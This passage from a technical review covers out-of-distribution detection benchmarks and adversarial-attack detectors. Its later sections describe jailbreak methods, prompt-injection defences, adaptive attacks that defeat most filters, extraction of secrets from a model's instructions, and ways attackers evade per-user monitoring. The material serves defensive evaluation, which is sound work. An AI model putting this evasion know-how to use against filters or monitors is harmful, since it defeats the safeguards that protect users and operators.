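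In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) use a coarser kind of abstention, accepting or rejecting the new inputs as a batch. If the batch passes their test, the classifier's error on it is guaranteed to be low, and a batch with the same distribution as the training inputs must pass with high probability. They give algorithms for halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary), intersections of halfspaces and decision trees, when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are uniformly random bit strings. The rule must also fit the new data well, so this result too depends on an assumption about labels that the test can't check.

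One of their methods compares moments of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations, between the training distribution and the new batch. It uses two simple polynomials, one always above the rule's output and one always below it, that are close together on average over the training distribution. The average gap between them depends only on these moments. If the moments match in the new batch, the gap is small there too, and a polynomial fitted to the training data remains accurate. Comparing moments takes far less data than comparing the full distributions.

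The early tests could reject an entire batch because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave versions that tolerate moderate shifts, and efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs, for classes that include decision trees and intersections of halfspaces. Later work extended batch testing to some neural networks and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for those with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, under certain conditions on the training distribution. The image and language models now in use have many more layers.

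## Benchmark experiments on natural shifts

The impossibility results above concern the worst possible Q. Natural shifts, such as fog or an unfamiliar animal, may be much easier to detect. Researchers test this with benchmarks. They take several collections of unfamiliar inputs, treat each as one example of Q, and measure how well a detector separates it from ordinary inputs. Most benchmarks use photographs and focus on semantic shift.

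### Building a benchmark

More than 100 papers have tested detectors on such varied combinations of data that their results are hard to compare. To address this, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out common tests for image classifiers, which papers from 2026 still use. Its leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (OpenOOD, 2023), covers six settings and 40 methods.

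The CIFAR-10 test uses a classifier trained on the usual 50,000 images. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,000 form the ordinary test set and the other 1,000 are used for tuning. The OOD images come from public collections. Near-OOD images resemble those in CIFAR-10 and come from Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whose small photographs show 100 other kinds of object. Far-OOD images differ more obviously and include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Some collections overlapped with the CIFAR classes, so the benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 scenes. The detector scores every image, and its results are averaged separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

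The ImageNet test has 45,000 ordinary images. Its near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images. The far sets are Textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to define which other images are similar to them, so Zhang and colleagues called a set "near" if detectors did badly on it. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how the sets were grouped.

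Benchmarks for a single field can define more naturally how close OOD data is to the ordinary data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) uses parts of one collection of tissue images as ordinary, covariate-shifted and near-OOD data. One of its far-OOD sets has 29,675 image crops from slides with a different stain.

### Choices that flatter a detector

The most direct way to get a good result is to tune the detector on the OOD images that will later test it. ODIN's developers did this, and Zhang and colleagues list the original Mahalanobis work as another example. Under OpenOOD's rules, where the tuning images come from separate classes, the full version that detected 96.4% of house numbers in its developers' test has an average AUROC of only 0.74 on CIFAR-10's far sets. (The networks and OOD sets also differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.)

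Outlier exposure carries a similar risk. If the training outliers and the test images share classes, detection turns into ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw.

Easy OOD sets also raise detectors' scores. Most sets in the older literature would count as far-OOD, and two popular ones contained obvious image artefacts, so a detector could flag their images from the artefacts alone. A milder form of this problem is hard to avoid. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, point out that OOD images from a different source may also differ in ways unrelated to their content, and that a detector can use those differences.

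Pre-training can also leak the supposedly unfamiliar classes, because many classifiers first learn from a very large collection that may contain them. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, therefore recommends training from scratch or making sure the pre-training data excludes the OOD images.

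Labelling mistakes can instead make a detector's score too low. If an "OOD" photograph contains one of the classifier's own classes, a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. The NINCO paper reports such images in the ImageNet benchmarks it inspected.

### OpenOOD results

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues, listing the near average before the far average. ASH, a method related to ReAct, removes most of a late layer's values and simplifies the rest.

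| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| ODIN | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
| ReAct | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
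| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.93 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.81 | not run |

No detector is best on every dataset. ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Progress on near shifts has also been slow. On ImageNet, the near AUROC of the 2016 softmax baseline is within about 0.02 of ASH's. Changing the classifier's training helped more. With AugMix, which trains on varied versions of each image, ASH's near AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.82, the best near result on ImageNet in that comparison.

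A detector with an AUROC above 0.8 can still miss most OOD images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports both AUROC and FPR@95 for CIFAR-10, and *AOE* (2026) reports both for outlier exposure and for its own variant, which recalibrates the outliers' labels.

| Detector and ordinary data | Near AUROC | Near FPR@95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
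| ODIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 76% | 0.88 | 58% |
| ViM, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 45% | 0.93 | 25% |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.96 | 13% |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 31% | 0.81 | 55% |
| AOE, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 31% | 0.86 | 46% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure does better on the near sets than on the far ones, probably because its training outliers, photographs from 597 other ImageNet classes, are much more like the near set Tiny ImageNet than like digits or textures. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, in its comparison, Generalized ODIN had the best far results on CIFAR-100 but the worst near results on every dataset.

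These rankings also depend on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to have better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to call a real decline but suggests that extra accuracy no longer brings better detection. ReAct was among the detectors that lost most on the more accurate networks, so its good results on standard networks may not carry over to an operator's own network.

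### Vision-language detectors

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned images and can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. It classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The simplest detector applies softmax to these similarities and uses the maximum as its score. Other detectors add "negative labels", which name things outside the known classes, and use the known names' share of the total similarity as the score. If "runway" is a known class and "helipad" is a negative label, a picture of a landing pad might match "helipad" better, which would lower its score.

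*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) proposes a way to choose these labels. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, its detector reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR@95 of 18% on Textures, a far set. On NINCO, a near set, its AUROC is 0.84 and its FPR@95 is 61%, so it still accepts most of the OOD images. The NINCO result is better than the near averages in the first table, although a single set is not directly comparable with an average.

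The detector with negative labels often did worse than the simple softmax score when *COOkeD* (2025) tested vision-language detectors on ordinary data that the models handle less well, such as textures. With textures as the ordinary data, none of the existing detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on near-OOD images. COOkeD adds a classifier trained on the ordinary data, which narrowed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results.

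The hardest recent test comes from mistakes in ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators examined each image using reverse image search and AI descriptions. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, returned 962 to the ordinary data because they showed a known class, and set aside 980 as ambiguous. At least 1.3% of the 50,000 supposedly ordinary validation images therefore had no correct label.

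Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors. The best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, and the best detector for ResNet-50 had 80.2%. For eight vision-language models without negative labels, the best result was 87.0%. No combination in the study got below 51%, so the lowest figures appear to come from detectors with negative labels. With only 655 images, chance variation can move a figure by almost 4 percentage points either way. These images are also harder than a typical unfamiliar photograph, because a person had mistaken each one for an ImageNet class.

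### Why classifier-based scores fail

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve the problem. The earlier Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.537 for dogs came from a network that was 95% accurate on its own classes. Output scores failed in a similar example, where a small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

To see how far this limits larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to separate ordinary from OOD features in four ImageNet classifiers. No operator could build this oracle, because it learns from the same kind of OOD images it has to detect. It still made errors on held-out images, especially those from the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error for any score based on those features. This is slightly too strong, because the oracle was a linear classifier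 and a nonlinear one might separate the features better. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of the irreducible error.

Even when the features do contain the difference, a detector has to use the directions in feature space that show it. Li and colleagues analysed ordinary and OOD features together and kept only the 32 to 256 directions in which they varied most, choosing the number that gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions depended on Q. For one network, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

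Output scores did poorly on the same three OOD sets. Across 14 networks, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy all averaged above 60%. The networks had low confidence on ordinary photographs that show several known classes, and the AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. But the networks were as confident about pictures of stripes as about ordinary images.

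Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training it to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on ordinary pairs of sentences. On pairs drawn from image captions, the output scores had an FPR@95 of 95.0% to 95.7%, no better than chance, since the threshold also accepts 95% of ordinary pairs. On pairs from a question-answering dataset, the paper's text gives an FPR@95 above 92%, but its detailed results list 82.6% to 88.4%. The captions are a debatable test because the same three labels still apply to them, so accepting them is a mistake only if the operator wants an alarm for covariate shift.

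Generative models did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit of a Gaussian model to ImageNet features, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, in line with the earlier argument that density is the wrong quantity. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often rebuild noisy pictures of textures accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

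The main response to these problems is broad pre-training. A network trained on a wide range of images may learn to distinguish dogs from cats even if its final task does not require it. Li and colleagues grant that this generally improves detection. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR@95 was 85% for ResNet-18 and 45% for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that simple detectors on the features of such networks do well on small image benchmarks without any class labels, and that the choice of detector matters less as the networks grow. The harder OpenOOD sets remained difficult.

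Li and colleagues answer that the oracle's error was still over 5% for the largest network. A 5% error here means an AUROC of 0.95, which corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 25% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Actual detectors did worse than the oracle.

Another reply is that a detector may not need to recognise every kind of shift. The experiment with selected directions also shows how much an operator can gain by knowing which shift to expect. A detector chosen for fog can be useful against fog even if it would miss a new kind of aircraft on the runway.

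### Accuracy lost to outlier exposure

Li and colleagues found the loss of accuracy after outlier exposure by comparing two ResNet-18 networks. They trained both on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using the same 597 ImageNet classes as OpenOOD for the outliers, and repeated this three times. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic shifts, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers.

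They then tested both networks on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. Two of the three test sets contained photographs from other sources, and the third contained CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur. These are the images on which accuracy fell by more than 10%.

OpenOOD's standard figures barely show this loss in accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is 95.1% without outlier exposure and 94.6% with it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report a significant loss on ordinary images too. An operator considering outlier exposure should therefore also measure accuracy under the covariate shifts that the system has to tolerate. For a camera that must work in light mist, the loss could outweigh the better detection of strange objects.

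### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Whether a detector should flag a foggy image depends on what the alarm is for. OpenOOD has a "full-spectrum" version that adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ordinary test set. Zhang and colleagues count alarms on these added images as mistakes. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%, and the softmax score's dropped from 0.76 to 0.61. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% on the standard set to 54% on the enlarged one, so some of the alarms counted as mistakes would have stopped wrong answers.

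Guérin and colleagues had earlier tested detectors by the model errors they catch. They paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine OOD sets, of which three had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial images. Using two network architectures with each of the 27 pairs gave 54 test cases.

Before testing real detectors, they simulated a perfect one, which used the true labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ordinary one. In most of the 18 cases with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share of errors in the cases with covariate shift and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

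The 7% depends heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. Their CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary images. On a test of 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the new ones, so the perfect detector misses about 6% of all errors. If only 2% of 10,000 inputs came from new classes, the classifier would make about 617 errors on the 9,800 ordinary images and 200 on the 200 new ones, and the same detector would miss about 76% of all errors. When OOD inputs are rare, most errors occur on ordinary inputs, and OOD detection can't do much to catch them.

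The brightened CIFAR-10 images described earlier raise the further problem of what "perfect" means. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of original and brightened images, and that the detector flags every brightened one:

| Brightness factor | Classifier accuracy | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
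| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five alarms discard a correct answer. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about four times as harmful as losing a correct one. At a factor of 3, it only has to be more than 1.2 times as harmful. Where OOD begins for a monitor depends on the model and the harm its errors do, as well as on the images.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors: the Mahalanobis distance, a box method, and the softmax and energy scores with and without ReAct. The rankings depended on whether the goal was to catch the model's errors or to catch OOD images. The box method was clearly the most cautious in the error test but not in the OOD test, and ReAct's benefits were also easier to see in the error test. For detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the one that best balanced missed detections and false alarms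 on each test. An operator without labelled OOD data could not do this, so the absolute results are optimistic.

They also tried fitting the boxes only to training images that the network had classified correctly. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left the share of justified alarms at 68%. The gain is small, but it was consistent across the 54 cases and takes almost no extra effort.

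### What a benchmark reveals about an unknown Q

The false-alarm rate does not depend on Q, so an operator can estimate it from ordinary data alone. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because each OOD set measures it for only one Q. If the real Q is a mixture of the tested sets, the detection rate lies between the lowest and highest rates on those sets. At the usual threshold, the detector with selected negative texts catches 82% of the images from Textures and 39% of those from NINCO, so it would catch between 39% and 82% of any mixture of the two. The average of 60% applies only if images from the two sets are equally common.

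There is no such range for a Q outside the tested sets. For example, with EVA02-L, one of the strongest classifiers Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the FPR@95 on their new images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, even when they picked the best of the 21 detectors separately for each OOD set. Anyone relying on the NINCO result would have badly underestimated how many of the new images the detector would miss.

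The 49,000 images in SSB-hard measure a detector's performance on SSB-hard very precisely, but ImageNet's five OOD sets are only five examples of the inputs a deployed model might receive. Success on any number of sets cannot prove the claim that a detector works on everything, though a single failure would disprove that claim.

Developers can better judge how a detector handles unfamiliar shifts by holding out whole kinds of shift for testing. For the runway network, they might choose the detector and its settings using fog and sensor noise, then test it on landing pads. If its detection rate drops sharply, they have found a weakness that testing on more fog would not have revealed. However, developers can only hold out shifts they have thought of, and an attacker can look for others.

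## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

Developers usually measure a detector's average detection rate over a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker can keep trying and needs only one input to get through. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing the detector, the detection rate is 98%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure, or who can study the detector beforehand, will probably need fewer attempts.

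### Image detectors, 2017 to 2022

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An unaware attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. A fully informed attacker knows the detector's design and parameters. A partly informed attacker knows the design and training method, but has to train a substitute detector on other data and hope that attacks on it also work on the original.

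Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than some of the developers had. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Two of the detectors learn from examples of adversarial images. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the unaware attacker's images, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner therefore measured how much more the attacker had to change each image. The average distance from the original was 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 with one detector and 2.31 with the other, an increase of roughly 10%. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%, and the altered photographs still looked like the originals.

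In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) went back to an attacker unaware of the detector, but tried several attacks on each image. They counted a detection only if the detector caught every altered version that fooled the classifier. Under this strict rule, a detector that catches each of four attacks 90% of the time, independently, catches all four on only 66% of images.

The drop in AUROC on CIFAR-10 varied by detector. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image with those for a simplified copy. Its AUROC for one group of attacks was 0.93 when they all used the standard objective, and 0.75 when the test combined four objectives. One of those objectives alone reduced it to 0.74. A detector that uses the statistics of natural images lost at most about 5 percentage points. MagNet, which relies partly on reconstruction error, lost about 2, but its AUROC for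 two of the four groups of attacks was already close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Training on known attacks gave little protection against other kinds. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, a detector's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when Granese and colleagues tested it on a kind of attack missing from its training data.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

When an attack fails, either the defence works or the attack was too weak. Weak attacks are easy to build by accident, and Carlini and Wagner note that the most obvious way to attack a detector often makes it look far more robust than it is. Tramèr's reduction gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) add a practical check in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modify the network so that an adversarial example is sure to exist,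 then test whether the attack can find it.

For each test image, the check generates random altered versions, some well inside the permitted amount of change and others exactly at its limit. It then replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the mildly altered versions in one class and the strongly altered ones in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every strongly altered version is an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted range and gets a different class from the original.

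The researchers then run their original attack on the modified network. A solution certainly exists, so an attack that often fails to find one cannot support a claim of robustness. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The researchers also run a purely random search for comparison, because the check is too easy if random guessing does nearly as well as the attack.

An attack on a detector must change the predicted class without raising an alarm, so it has to pass two versions of the check. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector was tuned for the original problem and may rarely raise an alarm on the modified one. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector flags, and the attack has to find an image that raises an alarm.

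Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 published defences, including three detectors, and 11 of the original evaluations failed it. The developers of one detector had reported 99% accuracy under attack, but their attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular version of the check and 63% on the inverted version. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy under attack to below 12%.

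Passing the check is necessary but does not guarantee that an evaluation is reliable. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the researchers had aimed a sound attack at the wrong labels and the other because the check was too easy. Four improved attacks defeated the defences but still failed the check, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

### Content filters and known jailbreaks

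Language-model filters look better when the attacks are fixed. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten known jailbreak methods on seven language models. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For most of the methods, Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, caught about 70% to 100% of attacks at the input.

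The table gives the share of prompts that each filter flagged at the input. The last two columns cover attacks on GPT-4o. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task, and Crescendo spreads it over a conversation.

| Filter | Harmless requests | Plain harmful requests | CodeChameleon | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 5% | 77% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 39% | 95% |
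| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 100% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 0% | 97% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Prompt Guard's perfect detection rate here doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because it flagged every harmless request too. The harmless requests were unusually hard to classify, such as one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so false alarms would probably be rarer on everyday messages.

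GradSafe, which examines the language model's gradients, caught 97% of the Crescendo attacks and none of the CodeChameleon ones. An attacker who had seen these results could pick CodeChameleon without understanding how GradSafe works. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated how well jailbreaks work by testing language models without filters. This is a fair point about attackers who do not adapt, but most of these attacks were not designed to evade filters, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to filters.

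### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, including detectors, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time (cited in Munirathinam).

Tests of DataFilter show how much a defense's success can depend on the attacker. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DataFilter, a small language model, to remove injected instructions from emails, web pages and other outside text before the main model reads it. DataFilter deletes text without raising an alarm, but an operator could treat each deletion as one.

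They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for an assistant that uses tools and reads text from outside sources. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For fixed attacks, this is the success rate of the most successful of four types. PromptArmor is a similar defence that uses a large language model to find the injected text.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Hand-written adaptive attacks | Automated adaptive attacks |
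|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 15.7% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.7% | not reported | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | not reported | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 0.0% | 83% |

DataFilter stopped almost all of the hand-written attacks, but testing with these alone would have overstated its protection. They took DataFilter into account but were weak, and even with no defence they succeeded less often than the best fixed attack. The automated attacks came from a search that used a language model to improve them and assumed the attacker knew everything about the system and its defences. Wang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but useful as a worst case. DataFilter still did best of the defences they compared, but the automated attacks succeeded against it 83% of the time, a rate few operators would accept.

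Zhang and colleagues found a similar collapse in detectors that use a language model's internal signals. One of these, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the hidden states resemble those that usually precede a refusal. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught almost none of the adaptive attacks. In total, 78% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna both evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer.

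Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. They attribute this partly to MTK being hard to optimise against directly. That could be an advantage, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that image defences often looked robust only because they unintentionally hindered the attacker's search, so the 85% could reflect either a good detector or a weak attack. An independent attack, preferably one that had passed a check with planted examples, would help to show which.

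### An output filter with no recorded leaks

Filtering is easier when the operator can list exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defence configurations and an undefended model. The language model's instructions contained three secrets, including an authentication token. An automated attacker tried to extract them with ten attacks per round and used the replies to improve the next round.

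One defence, which screened inputs with fixed patterns and a language-model classifier, had a near-complete leak in round 39, after at most 390 attacks. Four defences that relied on prompt instructions or formatting lasted 49 to 277 rounds. None of these five had leaked that badly in a first test of 25 rounds. The serious failures came suddenly, after long periods with only minor leaks, so a short test would have made most of the defences look much safer than they were.

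The output filter blocks any response that contains a piece of the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which add up to 30,000. Three of the runs used the output filter alone, and the other three combined it with the other defences.

This result is real, but the zero means only that the scoring program found no recognisable copy of the protected text. The filter searches for known strings, and the scoring program uses similar string matching, so a secret that the model reworded or encoded could pass the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The result doesn't apply to harmful answers in general, because nobody can list all of their possible wordings in advance. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

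### Combining independent signals

Munirathinam argues for combining detectors that use unrelated signals. An attacker then has to evade all of them with the same input, which he considers harder than evading a stronger version of one detector. Three independent detectors that each catch 60% of fixed attacks together catch 94%, but if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 14%. Even if the detectors miss different fixed attacks, some inputs may evade all of them, and an adaptive attacker will search for those inputs.

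His own tests are small. His word-alignment detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he adapted the attacks to it. Adaptation also cut the detection rate of another detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, from 100% to 0%. The full combination caught all 20 of the inputs that had defeated the style detector, and it caught 14 of them when run without its trained classifier.

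This supports the idea that the detectors fail on different inputs. But he had adapted those attacks only to the style detector, so the other detectors in the combination faced attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The sample is also too small to be confident that the detection rate is perfect, since 20 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

In a separate test with 50 business documents, the style detector caught none of the 30 that contained injections. A combination without the trained classifier caught 22 but, going by Munirathinam's accuracy figures, wrongly flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

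Deep and colleagues provide better evidence, because their attacker adapted to the combination as a whole. They removed the output filter from the combined defences and ran 5,000 attacks. Only 23 caused any leak, and the highest severity was 0.10. A single secret counts for 0.30, so the program found no complete secret in any response. Each of the other defences had suffered a near-complete leak on its own within 2,770 attacks. The combination did much better, at least against this attacker and within 5,000 attempts.

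### Suspicious sequences of queries

Adaptive attackers often have to experiment on the target system, and their experiments may be easier to recognise than the final attack. A monitor that tracks each user could intervene during the hundreds of attempts that Deep and colleagues' attacker needed.

Munirathinam's "fatigue tracker", named after the way repeated stress weakens a material, keeps an exponentially weighted moving average of the scores from each source. The usual formula is

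m_t = (1 − λ)m_{t−1} + λs_t

where s_t is the latest score and λ determines how quickly older scores lose their influence. Suppose that a single query raises an alarm at a score of 0.8, λ is 0.2, and a user's average starts at 0.1. The user then sends a series of probing queries that each score 0.6. None of them raises an alarm, but the average passes 0.5 after the eighth. The system could respond by lowering the user's threshold to 0.55, which would block the ninth.

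In Munirathinam's test, the tracker received ten queries that scored just below the threshold, then blocked a later query from the same source with a score it would normally allow. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but one scripted sequence cannot show how many attackers it would catch or how many ordinary users it would block. He also argues that attackers can read the published code but not each deployment's accumulated history. That makes the tracker's behaviour harder to predict, though attackers can still learn something from which queries get through.

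Attackers can avoid a tracker of this kind by spreading their queries over many accounts or by developing their attacks on another model. Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker used a substitute model, where the original model's operator could not see the attempts, and the attacks still worked on the original model.

An attack can also consist of a whole sequence of messages, as with Crescendo, where each message may look harmless on its own. Xin and colleagues found that filters could still recognise the finished conversation as harmful. But the filter has to examine the whole conversation, and by then the model may already have answered some of the earlier messages.

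### Attackers who want an alarm

An alarm can stop a task, block a user or take up a reviewer's time, so an attacker may try to trigger one. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this risk, but their results contain an example. With no defence, one crude type of attack on AgentDojo succeeded only 3.2% of the time, and the assistant still completed 72.3% of its tasks. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the assistant completed only 29.5% of its tasks, compared with 71.1% when there was no attack.

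The detector mostly worked, but it would have helped an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the assistant. With DataFilter, which removes the suspicious passage and lets the task continue, the assistant completed 72.7% of its tasks under the same attack.

Harmless text can trigger alarms too. DataSentinel, another detector of injected instructions, reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 81.4% to 36.6% when there was no attack. Ordinary documents often contain commands, such as items on a to-do list. An early version of DataFilter, which did not see the user's request, stopped every attack by deleting all sentences that looked like instructions, including harmless ones. An attacker could exploit such a weakness by filling a document with harmless commands.

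MTK did better on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. It flagged 2% of these prompts at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary ones. But Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from a fixed benchmark, and an attacker could search for similar prompts that MTK does flag.

Small changes to an image may also make a detector flag it. In the inverted version of Zimmermann and colleagues' check, an attack must find an altered image that the detector flags, and their new attack succeeded on nearly every image. They used modified networks, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that an attacker could do the same to a deployed system.

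Attackers can also hide a real attack by setting off false alarms. If reviewers already face 500 false alarms a day and an attacker adds 500 harmless messages that the detector flags, reviewers may take longer to reach the real attack. A detector that tracks user histories could also let an attacker disrupt service for particular users. If everyone in an office shares one network address and the detector treats it as a single source, one person's probing could get a colleague's harmless but borderline query blocked.

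## Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody sorts a deployed system's inputs into ordinary and contaminated ones beforehand. Published evidence on how detectors behave in deployment comes mostly from hospitals, which keep dated records, and from companies that filter requests to language models. Most of the medical studies are replays, in which researchers run a detector on stored records to see when it would have raised an alarm. These studies use real inputs, but no doctor had to act on the alarms.

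### Chest X-rays at the start of the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. A classifier checked the X-rays for 14 signs of disease. The drift detector combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's outputs and compared batches using MMD, the test based on average similarity.

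The detector reacted to the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 and to the end of the first wave, both times after a delay. Although the inputs had shifted, the classifier's average AUROC for telling images with a disease from images without it barely changed. But this measure covers only the 14 listed signs, and Kore and colleagues warn that a classifier may label a new disease as normal.

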